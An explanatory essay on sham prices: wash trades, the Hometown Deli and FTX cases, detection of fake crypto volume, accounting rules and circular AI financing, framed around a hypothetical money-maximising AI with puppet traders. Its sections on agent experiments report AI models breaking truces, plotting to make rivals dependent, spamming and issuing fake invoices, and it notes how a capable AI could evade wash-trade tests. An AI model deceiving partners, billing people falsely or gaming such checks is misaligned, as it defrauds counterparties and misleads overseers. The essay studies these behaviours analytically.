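In a complaint, the US markets regulator, the SEC (2022), distinguishes wash trades from matched trades. A wash trade doesn't change the beneficial owner, the person who really gains or loses from holding the asset. In a matched trade the asset may change owners, but whoever places one order knows that a matching order is coming from the other side. If Alice and Bob legally owned their tokens, they would be making a matched trade, but the price would be as meaningless as in a wash trade because the AI chose it.

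### What the sham costs

Most exchanges charge fees on the shares traded, but the sham price raises the marked value of the whole holding. If the man with the shares pays 1% on each side, he spends $20 to add $9 million to his marked wealth. An AI that owns the exchange would pay the fees to itself.

The puppets also need reserves to trade with. If the AI's designers insisted that Bob actually hand over the bread, he would need a million loaves, about 27 years of the settlement's surplus. But Alice could sell him a millionth of a token for one loaf. That would set the same price, and the puppets could trade the same loaf back and forth.

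A real seller is much more expensive. Suppose the bakers hold 500 tokens between them and find out what Bob is paying. They will all want a million loaves for each token. If P is the price the AI wants to show, v is what a token is really worth, and n is the number of tokens outsiders can sell, then buying them all at the fake price loses the AI

n × (P − v) loaves.

With P at a million, v at one and n at 500, this is almost 500 million loaves, or nearly 14,000 years of surplus. At a price of two loaves, the AI would lose only 500 loaves, or five days' surplus, and would double the marked value of its hoard. So an AI can afford to support a false price if it exaggerates only a little or if outsiders have very little to sell.

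The bakers could also lower the price by trading with each other. If one sells another a token for a loaf, the latest price is one loaf again, and the hoard loses 99.9999% of its marked value. Alice and Bob can restore the price a second later, but the AI would have to make sure that they always traded last. If its designers had told it to average the price over all trades, the puppets would have to trade far more than the bakers do. It would be simpler for the AI to ban the bakers from trading.

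### The $100 million delicatessen

Your Hometown Deli opened in Paulsboro, New Jersey, in 2015. It was the only business of Hometown International, whose shares began trading in October 2019 at about $1. By April 2021, according to an SEC press release (2022), the price was nearly $14, which valued the company at about $100 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported its revenue and losses, and Insurance Journal's *Man Tied to $100 Million NJ Deli Scam Gets 21 Months* (2026) reported the price at which the company sold the deli.

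| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Company at its latest share price, April 2021 | about $100 million |
| Revenue in 2020 | $13,976 |
| Loss in 2020 | $624,438 |
| Sale price of the shop | $15,000 |
| Sale price of the shop's inventory | $700 |

The hedge fund manager David Einhorn drew his investors' attention to the company in April 2021. "The pastrami must be amazing," he wrote.

The SEC's complaint describes how James Patten, a childhood friend of the deli's owner, produced this price with Peter Coker Sr. and his son, Peter Coker Jr. First, the younger Coker acquired 3.5 million shares, about two-thirds of the total at the time, from the couple who ran the deli. He then transferred them to companies he secretly controlled, at $0.0015 a share, or $5,250 in total, when the market price was about $4. At $13.80 a share, the shares' marked value was over $48 million.

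The men also gave shares to relatives and friends and obtained the log-in details for their trading accounts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Father and Son Sentenced for Role in International Market Manipulation Scheme* (2025). At noon on 1 March 2021, one of these accounts placed an order to buy at $13.85. A minute later, an account in the name of Patten's girlfriend's mother placed an order to sell at the same price, from the same internet address. The two accounts traded 100 shares for $1,385. Trades of this size supported a valuation more than 70,000 times that amount.

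The scheme was easier because few other people were trading. The U.S. Department of Justice (2022) notes in its indictment that stocks on this kind of market are easy to manipulate because they often trade thinly and one group may control most of the available shares. The men still watched for outside traders. Patten used weekly reports of how much each brokerage account had traded to check that accounts linked to the group made up most of the volume, and in one email he reported that everyone was "playing nice".

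They needed puppet shareholders as well as puppet traders, because the company had to have at least 50 shareholders to move to a more prominent market. A firm that the elder Coker partly controlled gave blocks of 100 to 500 shares to 21 people, almost all of whom had some connection to the men or to a business partner.

None of this produced $100 million that anyone could spend. In April 2020, the company sold 2.5 million new shares to three investors in Hong Kong for $1 each, about a quarter of the market price. Within weeks, Patten had moved more than $534,000 of the proceeds to the Cokers and their companies. The men hoped to make much more by merging the company with a real business and selling their shares in the excitement, but before they could, journalists began asking why a deli was worth $100 million.

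All three pleaded guilty to securities fraud and conspiracy. In May 2025, a judge sentenced the elder Coker to six months in prison and a $500,000 fine, and his son to 40 months and a $250,000 fine. Patten was sentenced to 21 months in July 2026. The judge found that the scheme had cost investors more than $5 million, while Patten had made a little over $100,000.

The men wanted money they could spend, so they needed outsiders and had to advertise the price, which invited questions about the underlying business. A money-maximiser that only wanted a high marked value would have no reason to sell, so it could keep everybody else out and continue the sham trades indefinitely.

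### FTX's own token

Sam Bankman-Fried was the majority owner of both FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Alameda Research, a trading firm. FTX created a token called FTT and gave Alameda a large quantity for free. In a complaint against two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, the SEC (2022) alleged that Alameda then used FTT as collateral to borrow billions of dollars from outside lenders.

According to the complaint, FTX and Alameda valued FTT and related tokens at the trading price, although the two companies owned most of the supply and little of it was in circulation. If Alameda had tried to sell its holdings, the price would have fallen. Alameda also allegedly bought FTT automatically on several exchanges to keep the price up.

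Alameda's purchases of FTT from strangers differed from wash trades because the sellers received real money. But a firm can still gain from such purchases if they raise the price of a large enough holding. Suppose a firm owns 100 million tokens and spends $23 million on another million, which raises the price by $1. Its original tokens are now worth $100 million more at the latest price. If lenders lend 50 cents per dollar of collateral, the firm can borrow another $50 million against those tokens, more than twice what it spent.

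FTX usually sold a customer's collateral automatically when it no longer covered their debts. The SEC alleged that Alameda was the only customer exempt. The exemption protected both Alameda and the price of FTT, since a forced sale would have revealed how little buyers would pay for the tokens.

Bankman-Fried understood the general problem. In October 2022, commenting on events at another platform, he publicly distinguished an asset's "current price" from its "fair price" and warned about large positions in tokens that were hard to sell.

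A large independent seller appeared the following month. According to Axios' *U.S. securities regulator alleges price manipulation by FTX* (2022), FTT had sold for between $0.10 and $0.80 around its launch in 2019 and was trading at about $23 before the news site CoinDesk questioned the solvency of FTX and Alameda. Changpeng Zhao, head of the rival exchange Binance, then indicated that Binance would start selling its FTT. Customers demanded billions of dollars that FTX couldn't pay, and FTX and Alameda filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

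Before it collapsed, Alameda borrowed real money from lenders who believed an inflated price. So even an AI that wanted realisable value might fake its prices if there were independent lenders to fool. A sealed settlement would have no such lenders, so faking prices there would only help an AI that counted marked value.

### How to detect fake trades

A cryptocurrency exchange may fake trades for a different reason, which is to attract business. Ranking sites have listed exchanges by how much trading they report, and customers prefer busy ones, so an exchange can gain customers by trading with itself. In *Crypto Wash Trading*, Cong, Li and colleagues (2021) looked for evidence of this in about 448 million trades on 29 exchanges between July and November 2019. Three of the exchanges had a licence from New York's financial regulator. The researchers counted the other 26 as unregulated and divided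 them by web traffic into 10 better-known and 16 lesser-known ones.

They couldn't see who owned the accounts, so they looked at the sizes of the trades. Their first test used Benford's law, which says that in many natural collections of numbers, the share whose first digit is d is

log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

Under Benford's law, 30.1% of amounts start with the digit 1 and only 4.6% start with 9. The law tends to hold for amounts that grow by percentages. A trader's typical order has to double to get from 1 bitcoin to 2, but needs to grow by only 11% to get from 9 to 10, so it spends much longer starting with a 1. Somebody who makes up trade sizes may not reproduce this pattern.

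The second test relied on people's preference for round numbers, which a simple program that generates fake orders does not reproduce. On one licensed exchange, trades of exactly 0.02 bitcoin made up 16.4% of all trades between 0.015 and 0.025 bitcoin, while the most common unrounded size in that range made up 2.5%.

The third test examined very large trades. In ordinary markets, the share of trades larger than x is roughly proportional to x^−α, with α between 1 and 2. If α is 1.5, trades above 20 bitcoins are about a third as common as trades above 10.

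| Sign of fake trading | Licensed | Better-known unregulated | Lesser-known unregulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digits violate Benford's law in at least one currency | none | 20% | 50% |
| No clustering at round sizes | none | 30% | 50% |
| Large trades don't follow the usual pattern | none | 50% | 75% |

An exchange might fail one test by bad luck or narrowly pass all three, so the researchers also combined them. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a pattern at least this odd if the trades are normal. They added the natural logarithms of the three p-values, multiplied the sum by −2, and treated any result above 12.59 as suspicious. Three p-values of 0.1 are not very alarming individually, but together they give 13.8, which is over the limit. Three-quarters of the lesser-known exchanges failed this joint test.

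To estimate how much trading was fake, the researchers assumed that honest exchanges have a predictable ratio of unrounded to round trades. As a simplified example, suppose licensed exchanges have 70 unrounded trades for every 30 round ones. If another exchange reports 30 round trades and 270 unrounded ones, 70 of the unrounded trades are expected, and the other 200, two-thirds of the exchange's total, are probably fake.

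With a more careful version of this method, Cong and colleagues estimated that fake trades made up 77.5% of volume on the average unregulated exchange. The average was about 61% after they adjusted for differences between exchanges, such as age and web traffic. To check the method, they used two licensed exchanges to predict the third, and it classified less than 5% of that exchange's volume as fake.

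The evidence that many exchanges faked trades is strong, but the percentages are less certain. Legitimate trading programs also produce unrounded trades, and an unregulated exchange may attract more of them. Three of the better-known exchanges fit Benford's law for every currency and failed only one or two tests each, yet the method counted more than half their volume as fake. These exchanges may have faked trades skilfully, or the method may have counted some legitimate trades as fake. The data come from 2019, and several ranking sites stopped relying on volume alone after the study began to circulate.

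The researchers calculated that an exchange that faked 70% of its reported volume would move up 46 places in a popular ranking. A money-maximiser might have a similar incentive to fake trades if its designers told it to trust only prices from busy markets, since it could make a market look busy without adding any customers.

These tests would probably not catch a capable AI. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that wash traders may adapt, and an AI that had read their paper could choose its puppets' trade sizes so that they had the expected first digits, clustered at round numbers and included an occasional very large order. The deli investigators had better evidence because they could trace who controlled the accounts, and an investigator of a sealed settlement would need to do the same.

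### How accounts and laws exclude sham trades

Accountants have several rules to prevent a company from getting rich on paper by trading with itself. One is consolidation, which the international standard IFRS 10 requires. A parent company must combine its accounts with those of the companies it controls and remove all transactions between them.

Suppose the AI's bakery spends 50 tokens to bake 100 loaves and sells them to the AI's shop for 1,000 tokens. The shop sells them to the bakers for 100. The bakery reports a profit of 950 tokens, and the two businesses report total sales of 1,100. Consolidation removes the sale from bakery to shop, which leaves sales of 100 and a profit of 50. If the shop hasn't sold the bread yet, the group has no profit. Consolidation would also remove Bob's promise to Alice, because the bread he owes cancels the bread she expects.

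Some related parties are too independent to consolidate, such as a business owned by a company's director or a director's spouse. IAS 24 requires companies to disclose transactions with these parties so that readers can decide how far to trust the prices. This rule depends on honest disclosure. Hometown International's registration document, for example, falsely stated that none of the selling shareholders had a material relationship with the company.

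A third rule, from IFRS 13, values a holding at the price it would fetch in an orderly sale between a buyer and a seller who are independent, well informed, and willing rather than forced to trade. Alice and Bob aren't independent, so their price is not acceptable evidence of what a token is worth. If no genuine trades exist, a company may use a valuation model, but the model must estimate the price that independent buyers and sellers would agree on.

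The law treats some sham trades as crimes. The SEC charged Patten under section 9(a)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act, which covers trades that don't change the beneficial owner if their purpose is to create a misleading appearance about the market. It is less clear that a law like this would apply to an AI that traded openly with its puppets where nobody else was buying, because the AI might not be trying to mislead anyone. Consolidation doesn't depend on motive, so an accountant could cancel the trade even if nobody was misled.

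All these rules rely on someone outside the group to work out who controls whom. An AI that kept its own books could report Alice and Bob as unrelated parties.

### When AI companies finance their customers

Some deals between AI companies in 2025 and 2026 look a little like wash trades, because money returns to the company that supplied it. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker gets its cash back, records $10 billion in sales and owns part of its customer.

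The important difference is that the chips exist. If they cost $4 billion to make, the chipmaker has in effect traded $4 billion of production for a stake in the AI company. This may be a good investment if the AI company can use the chips to sell services to people who pay with their own money. If it can't, the chipmaker may lose what it spent, and its sales will have overstated demand. The two companies also have different owners, so nobody consolidates their accounts and the sale stays on the books.

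In actual arrangements, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), one company may finance a project, supply it with equipment and buy its services, which makes it hard to see who would bear a loss. Companies in these arrangements often use special purpose vehicles (separate companies set up for one project) and support them with leases, guarantees and promises to buy.

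The Bank of England has become more concerned about this. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), published that December, warned that growing links among AI firms, and between them and lenders, could increase the damage from a fall in share prices. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It said the rapid growth of this financing was deepening connections across the global financial system, making stress in one area increasingly likely to spread to another. It also said that AI investment had supported global growth and that the UK financial system had been resilient.

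Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expected hyperscalers, the technology companies that run the largest data centres, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. Their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion. This is what they have borrowed or may have to pay, not an estimate of losses. The Bank thought these commitments could come under strain if people began to expect less revenue from AI.

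The Bank warned about financial risk but did not call the deals fraudulent. A supplier can sensibly use a circular deal to help a customer who has good prospects but little cash, though the deal makes the supplier's sales weaker evidence of what independent customers would pay.

The AI could make a deal like this with one of its bakers. It lends him 1,000 tokens, and he spends them on an oven the AI has built. The tokens are back in the vault the same afternoon, as they would be after a trade with a puppet, and the AI can record a sale. But the baker now has an oven, and if it lets him bake four loaves a day instead of three, the settlement has more bread, which trades between Alice and Bob would never produce.

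## AI agents as trading partners

Alice and Bob, the AI's puppets, will trade at any price the AI chooses, because neither cares what they pay. To get a meaningful price without keeping any people, the AI would need trading partners that care what they pay.

### What a puppet lacks

To become a real counterparty, a puppet needs its own budget, its own goal and the power to refuse. Suppose the AI gives these to Bob one at a time.

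The AI first gives Bob a budget of three loaves a day, plus any tokens he earns. Bob can no longer promise a million loaves, because he has to deliver what he sells. But he still follows orders, so he will hand over all three loaves for nothing if the AI tells him to. The AI then gives him a goal, such as hearing as many songs as possible. Bob now has a reason to care about the price, but an order still overrides that goal. The AI can learn something from his price that it didn't decide itself only if he can also refuse.

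By then, Bob is much less convenient for the AI. If he needs tokens to reach his goal, he competes with the AI for them and for the ovens and flour used to earn them. If he doesn't need tokens, he can ignore the AI's offers or trade with other agents in a currency of their own. An independent partner may therefore take the money or refuse it, but a partner the AI controls adds no independent judgement of what the money is worth.

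### Partners with built-in wants

The AI might try to escape the dilemma by building partners whose wants are real but modest. *Ascended Economy?* describes a similar case, a philanthropist who sets up an organisation with a hard-coded preference for mathematics research, and adds that such an organisation would influence the economy only in proportion to its share of the money. An AI could therefore keep its partners weak by letting them hold very little money.

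In Alexander's example, a steel company and a mining-robot company supply each other forever, so trade without consumers is at least conceivable. But each would accept the other's product as readily as money, so they could barter. A money-maximiser would have to build partners with wants that only its tokens can satisfy.

Suppose the AI builds 100 machines. Each bakes three loaves a day, eats nothing, and wants to hear one song a day, which it can't sing for itself. The AI pays each machine one token for its three loaves and charges one token for a song. Every day the AI gets 300 loaves, three times what it could take from the human bakers, and by evening it has all its tokens back.

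These machines are better than puppets in one respect. Even if the AI programs them to value a song at a million loaves, they can't offer more than the three they have. But the price of a song is a poor guide to its value to anyone else, because the AI decided in advance how much the machines would want it.

Machines with limited wants also have limited demand for tokens. A machine that has heard its song has no use for a second token that day, so 100 machines accept only 100 tokens a day. The AI could program them to want endless songs, but the machines would then have a reason to seize more ovens or learn to sing.

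The power to refuse is even harder to build in. If the AI can reprogram a machine that turns down an offer, the refusal lasts only until the AI does so. To make refusal real, the AI would have to give up its access permanently, and it would do that only if its goal required independent partners. If its goal is realisable value and purchases from machines count, it has no reason to give up access, because obedient machines produce just as much.

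### Two people who won't buy from a better seller

Independent partners may refuse to buy from an AI even when it has the best goods. Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, illustrate this with an AI and two people, here called Ruth and Sam. There is only one coin, and whoever has it can spend it on one purchase per round. The seller then has the coin for the next round. The table shows how much each buyer benefits.

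| Buyer | From Ruth | From Sam | From the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | – | 5 | 100 |
| Sam | 100 | – | 80 |
| The AI | 30 | 30 | 1,000 |

Ruth gets 20 times as much from the AI as from Sam, but she can get it only once. The AI serves itself best, so once it has the coin it will buy from itself in every later round, and Ruth will never get the coin back. If she buys from Sam, she gets only 5, but Sam will spend the coin with her and she can buy from him again two rounds later.

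Let γ be Ruth's discount factor, which is how much a benefit in the next round is worth to her as a fraction of the same benefit now. Trading with Sam forever is worth

5 + 5γ² + 5γ⁴ + … = 5 ÷ (1 − γ²).

This is more than 100 if γ is above about 0.975. At 0.98, trading with Sam is worth about 126, so Ruth turns the AI down. At 0.9 it is worth only about 26, so she takes the AI's 100 and the coin is gone.

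Sam doesn't need to be patient, because he gets more from Ruth than from the AI even in a single round. The AI has no reason to spend the coin on a benefit of 30 when it can get 1,000 and keep the coin. So if Ruth is patient enough, it is an equilibrium for her and Sam to buy from each other while the AI buys from itself.

This protection is fragile. If the AI has the coin at the start, Ruth and Sam can never buy anything. The protection also depends on how much Sam likes Ruth's services. If he got 70 from her instead of 100, there would be a second equilibrium, in which Ruth and Sam each buy from the AI because they expect the other to.

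The example also leaves out most of what people do when they are short of money. Ruth and Sam can't give each other credit, and without the coin they can't even work for themselves. And the AI can't attract Ruth by promising to spend some of its income with her.

When the AI buys from itself, the coin does nothing. The AI makes something it values at 1,000, and the model records a payment from the AI to itself. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, point out that producing for yourself is equivalent to buying from a hidden partner that spends all its money with you. This describes Alice and Bob well. The same researchers treat all the AI agents that one company owns and controls as a single agent, so giving the AI a million puppets would change nothing in the example.

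The AI in the example keeps the coin because it prefers its own services. A money-maximiser would keep it because it wants coins, but Ruth and Sam would have the same reason to avoid trading with it. An AI that collects money and rarely spends it is a bad customer, so people who rely on customers for their income should hesitate to buy from it.

### How much better a seller has to be

Cai and colleagues work out a general condition for two agents, A and B, that care about their average benefit in the long run. Let p be the share of its money that A spends with B each round, and q the share that B spends with A. For each coin it spends, A gets a benefit of a from its own products or b from B's. In the long run, A holds q ÷ (p + q) of all the money, so its average benefit is

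[q ÷ (p + q)] × [pb + (1 − p)a].

If both agents spend everything with each other, p and q are both 1, so A holds half the money and gets b ÷ 2. If A stops buying while B continues, A ends up with all the money and gets a. A will therefore keep buying only if b is at least twice a, meaning that B's products are at least twice as good as A's own.

The same applies to B, and if either agent fails the test, both buy only from themselves. Even when both pass, they may not trade. If B never buys from A, A never gets back any money it spends with B, so it is always an equilibrium for both to refuse to trade.

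When there are more than two agents, an agent will buy only from itself if it serves itself better than any other agent can. The others will avoid it if they can get something from one another. Cai and colleagues also consider a group of two powerful AIs and two less capable humans, in which every buyer gets more from either AI than from either human. The group splits into two economies, with the AIs trading with each other or producing for themselves, and the humans doing the same.

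A money-maximiser might therefore find trading partners among other AIs, though they would need to be good at different things. It would be easiest to trade with agents that can't serve themselves at all, such as the machines that want songs but can't sing. If three agents each get nothing from their own products and the same benefit from either of the others', it is an equilibrium for each to split its money equally between the other two.

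The theory is weakest where people are desperate, because it counts only long-run averages. Someone who needs medicine this week will buy it from the AI even if the money never comes back. The theory also assumes a fixed money supply, and the researchers leave a growing one to future work. This limitation matters a great deal for an AI that issues its own tokens, since it can keep spending them without earning any back.

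### Experiments with AI agents in markets

Researchers have put AI agents into several kinds of simulated and real markets. In each one, people or their programs supplied the goals, the starting money and the final demand.

| Experiment | Goals | Starting money | Final demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents that need energy | Researchers' instructions and a daily charge | Energy from the researchers | A program that pays for solved puzzles |
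| Simulated vending machines | Instructions to maximise a bank balance | Simulated dollars | A formula for customers |
| Shop in an office | Instructions to make a profit | Real dollars from the organisers | Office staff |
| Online businesses | Instructions to make money | Real dollars from the organisers | The public |
| Classified adverts among colleagues | Interviews with the colleagues | $100 for each person | The same colleagues |
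| Simulated restaurants and contractors | Researchers' instructions | Simulated payments | Invented customers |

The energy experiment by Zhang and Shang comes closest to an economy of AIs with needs of their own. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, needed 3 a day to keep running and used 0.08 every time it called its language model. Each day, the agents could compete for three cybersecurity puzzles with rewards of 14, 22 and 34 units.

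In a trial without puzzles, the agents sent 83 messages and held elections, but they never gave one another energy. When Zhang and Shang added puzzles, agents in the 12 main simulations made 86 transfers. These came to 135 units of energy, about a seventh of the 944 units the agents earned. In two of the simulations, the agents made no transfers.

Much of this was help rather than purchases. Thirty-four transfers went to agents that couldn't afford the next day's charge, and 30 of the recipients survived it. Agents also traded votes for access to puzzles. One promised another a puzzle in return for its vote, but gave the puzzles to others after winning the election. It later admitted breaking the promise.

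When the researchers removed the instruction to survive but kept the daily charge, agents rescued one another about as often as before. So the demand for energy seems to have come more from the charge than from the instruction. A money-maximiser could likewise create demand for its tokens by making AI agents use them to pay for electricity, as the ration shop does with bread.

### Agents told to maximise a balance

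Another way to make an AI agent want money is to tell it to. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced a test in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine, partly to measure how well models can acquire capital. According to The Decoder, the model starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. Another language model writes the suppliers' emails, and a formula determines how much customers buy based on price, season, day of the week and weather.

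*Vending-Bench 2*, a later version from Andon Labs, covers a full simulated year and scores models only on their final bank balance. On its leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra averages $15,515 over five runs and Claude Opus 5 averages $11,182. A model can spend its balance on stock during the year, but the final balance buys nothing because the simulation is over.

The vending models pursued the number anyway, whereas Zhang and Shang's agents almost stopped transferring energy once it had no effect. The obvious difference is that the vending models were told to maximise the number. So a money-maximiser could probably get AI partners to accept a worthless token by telling them to collect as many as possible, which would make them money-maximisers too.

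The multi-agent version, Vending-Bench Arena, gives some idea of how AI agents might behave as trading partners. Several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. TechFeed reports that in a round in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Sol and Opus had averaged about $9,600 and $11,200 when they ran machines alone. One round is a small sample, but their lower totals are what we would expect if independent agents competed for the same customers.

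Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account that Sol persuaded rival models not to sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, then cut its own price to $2.14 to try to take their customers. All the models were buying the drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Opus was even less reliable. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi.

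Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how another model, Claude Fable 5, planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. The model wrote that it saw a chance to lock the competitor into "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". If the plan had worked, the competitor would still have had a name, an account and a machine, but it would have lost much of its power to refuse the model's terms.

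These results are weaker evidence about what the models would do with real money. The models were told to do whatever it takes to maximise the balance, and a model that recognises that it is in a game may play ruthlessly. But a money-maximising AI would have much the same goal, and no reason to value a trading partner's independence for its own sake.

### Customers who can say no

A customer simulated by a formula buys whenever the price is low enough, but real customers can ignore a seller completely. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic thought it came close to succeeding, but it failed in some curious ways.

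Later models have also struggled to earn money from strangers. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, the models had sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. One, Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done.

The models issued fake invoices totalling $12,431, which the researchers immediately voided. An invoice is only a claim on somebody, and the people billed had never agreed to buy anything, but an AI that treated invoices as money would have counted them as a success. The experiment cost nearly $3,200, mostly for running the models.

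Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets AIs choose their own business ideas and compete for profit in the real world. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models started five businesses each, and every business had $1,000 and a bank account. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. A business that sold same-day funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503.

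Comparing 77 hours with a simulated year would be unfair, and the rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers. Most new businesses run by people would also lose money in their first three days. Still, the models did much better when a programmer had decided in advance that customers would come, which an AI running a captive market can also decide.

### Agents that shop for people

AI agents can trade successfully when people supply the preferences. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they would like to buy and sell, then negotiated for them without asking them to approve any deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already owned. The employees then exchanged the actual goods.

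Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, represented some of the employees. On average, the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Yet employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

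This suggests another way around the dilemma. If a money-maximiser had to trade with agents that had their own budgets and goals and could refuse, it could look for weak negotiators. These agents would pass every test of independence but might not notice they were getting bad deals.

AI agents might not refuse much either. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market where some agents shopped for invented customers and others represented invented businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. With perfect search results, the best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers, but they did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. An AI seller could exploit such customers by answering first, without controlling them.

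In Project Deal, an employee called Mikaela told her agent that it could spend up to $5 on a gift for itself. It chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3, calling them "perfectly spherical orbs of possibility". The agent picked the gift and could have turned down the price, but the money and the idea of buying a gift were Mikaela's. It also isn't clear that the agent wanted the balls. Anthropic suspects that some of its agents' odder remarks came from playing the part of a human online, and the agent may have chosen a whimsical present for the same reason.

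## People who set prices and people who only act out trades

A list of the day's trades doesn't show whether the traders had any influence. The same list could come from a settlement where the bakers haggle all morning and decide between them who eats the spare bread, or from one where they pay one another a posted price for loaves the AI has already handed out.

A price-setter is a participant whose valuation of a good, meaning the most they would pay for it, can change its price. A ritual participant makes trades that have no effect on prices or on who gets what. We can tell them apart by changing a participant's valuation, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the price or the allocation changes. If a baker in the settlement with posted prices becomes twice as hungry, he still pays the same token and eats the same two loaves, so he is a ritual participant.

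A price can pass this test and still be a poor guide to how well a market serves people. If the bakers must buy a loaf or starve, they will bid against one another, and the price will respond to their bids. So four more conditions matter:

1. People can refuse a trade without punishment.
2. They have a tolerable alternative, so refusing doesn't mean going hungry.
3. They keep what they earn.
4. Whoever controls the market has not manufactured their wants.

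Ordinary markets meet these conditions only partly, since governments tax earnings and advertisers try to shape what people want. An AI that ran a sealed settlement could violate all four completely.

### Ten buyers and four loaves

Suppose four loaves are for sale and ten people each want one. The keenest would pay up to 10 tokens, the next 9, and so on down to 1. At any price between 6 and 7 tokens, exactly four people want to buy, so the market clears. At 5.50, five people would want the four loaves, and at 7.50 one loaf would be left over.

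The table shows what happens if one person changes their mind, first when the price is free to move and then when the AI decrees a price of 5. At that price, six people want a loaf, including the one who values it at exactly 5.

| Change | Free price | At a decreed price of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 to 7 | six people want four loaves |
| The buyer at 10 would now pay 20 | 6 to 7 | six people want four loaves |
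| The buyer at 7 would now pay 6.50 | 6 to 6.50 | six people want four loaves |
| The buyer at 6 would now pay 6.80 | 6.80 to 7 | six people want four loaves |
| The buyer at 2 would now pay 5.50 | 6 to 7 | seven people want four loaves |
| The buyer at 2 would now pay 12 | 7 to 8 | seven people want four loaves |

When the price is free to move, small changes in valuation matter only if they come from the buyers at 7 and 6, the last person to get a loaf and the first to miss out. Economists call these buyers marginal. The buyer at 10 can double his valuation without affecting anything. The buyer at 2 can move the price only by raising his valuation a lot. If he raises it to 12, for example, he gets the loaf that would have gone to the buyer at 7.

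When a price is fixed by decree, changes in what people want affect the queue but not the price, as in Soviet shops. The people in the queue are doing slightly more than acting out trades, because someone who badly wants bread can get up earlier and get a loaf ahead of someone who wants it less, though nobody could tell this from the price.

Even in a free market, most people don't set a given price. The AI could send away eight of the ten buyers, keep the two who would pay at most 7 and 6, and offer one loaf instead of four, and the price would still be between 6 and 7. An AI that needed a genuine price might need very few people.

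The other eight do make the price more robust. If the buyer at 6 no longer wanted to buy, the price in the market of ten could fall no lower than 5, because the next buyer would pay that much, whereas in the market of two it could fall to almost nothing.

The AI can also choose the price without decreeing it, because it sells the bread and decides how many loaves to offer. If it offers one loaf to the ten buyers, the price will be between 9 and 10, and if it offers nine, the price will be between 1 and 2. The buyers' valuations determine the price at each quantity.

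### A prison camp where prices moved

The prisoner-of-war camps where cigarettes served as money were captive markets whose traders really set prices. *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* (Radford, 1945) describes them from Radford's own time as a prisoner in Italy and Germany. His camps were for officers and normally held between 1,200 and 2,500 people. The captors supplied rations, and the Red Cross sent food parcels and cigarettes. Everyone got a roughly equal share, whether or not he traded. Men traded because they wanted different things from the same parcel.

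Prices moved whenever demand or supply changed. In hot weather, cocoa got cheaper and soap got more expensive. When prisoners learned to make strong alcohol from raisins and sugar, the market for dried fruit changed permanently. Bread came on Mondays and Thursdays, so by Sunday night the price of a ration had risen from seven cigarettes to eight, and one man always saved a ration to sell then.

News could move prices within minutes. Before breakfast one morning in March 1945, a rumour went round that parcels and cigarettes had arrived. Radford had failed to sell a treacle ration for three cigarettes, but now sold it for four. By ten o'clock somebody had denied the rumour, and nobody would buy treacle even for two.

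The prisoners' own leaders tried to stop this. A camp shop under the Senior British Officer published recommended prices, and officials could cross out any advertisement whose price differed by more than 5%. The scheme worked while the recommended prices were close to what people would have paid anyway. Then, in August 1944, supplies of parcels and cigarettes halved. Bread rose in price, chocolate and sugar fell, and German margarine, which nobody had wanted while there was Canadian butter, became valuable. The shop raised and lowered all its prices together but rarely changed the price of one food relative to another. Trade moved to the black market, and eventually the officials gave up.

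The shop's paper money also lost value. The shop issued notes called Bully Marks, each backed by food and at first worth one cigarette. After the August cuts, it was left with dried fruit and other things few people wanted, and the notes fell to four-fifths of a cigarette and then further. Holders eventually received everything they were owed, in cups of coffee and prunes.

These prisoners could not leave, but they met the four conditions better than many free workers do. A man who refused a trade still got his rations. He could try hundreds of other traders, he kept his cigarettes, and the guards had no interest in shaping his tastes. Captivity alone therefore doesn't make prices meaningless. It seems to matter more whether the captor runs the market and whether people eat regardless of what they sell.

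An AI could copy this arrangement by taking the Red Cross's role and letting the prisoners trade, though it would have to pay for the parcels. But the camps are a limited model for the bakers, because officers did not have to work for their captors and the camps produced very little. We can learn more from them about trade in finished goods than about wages.

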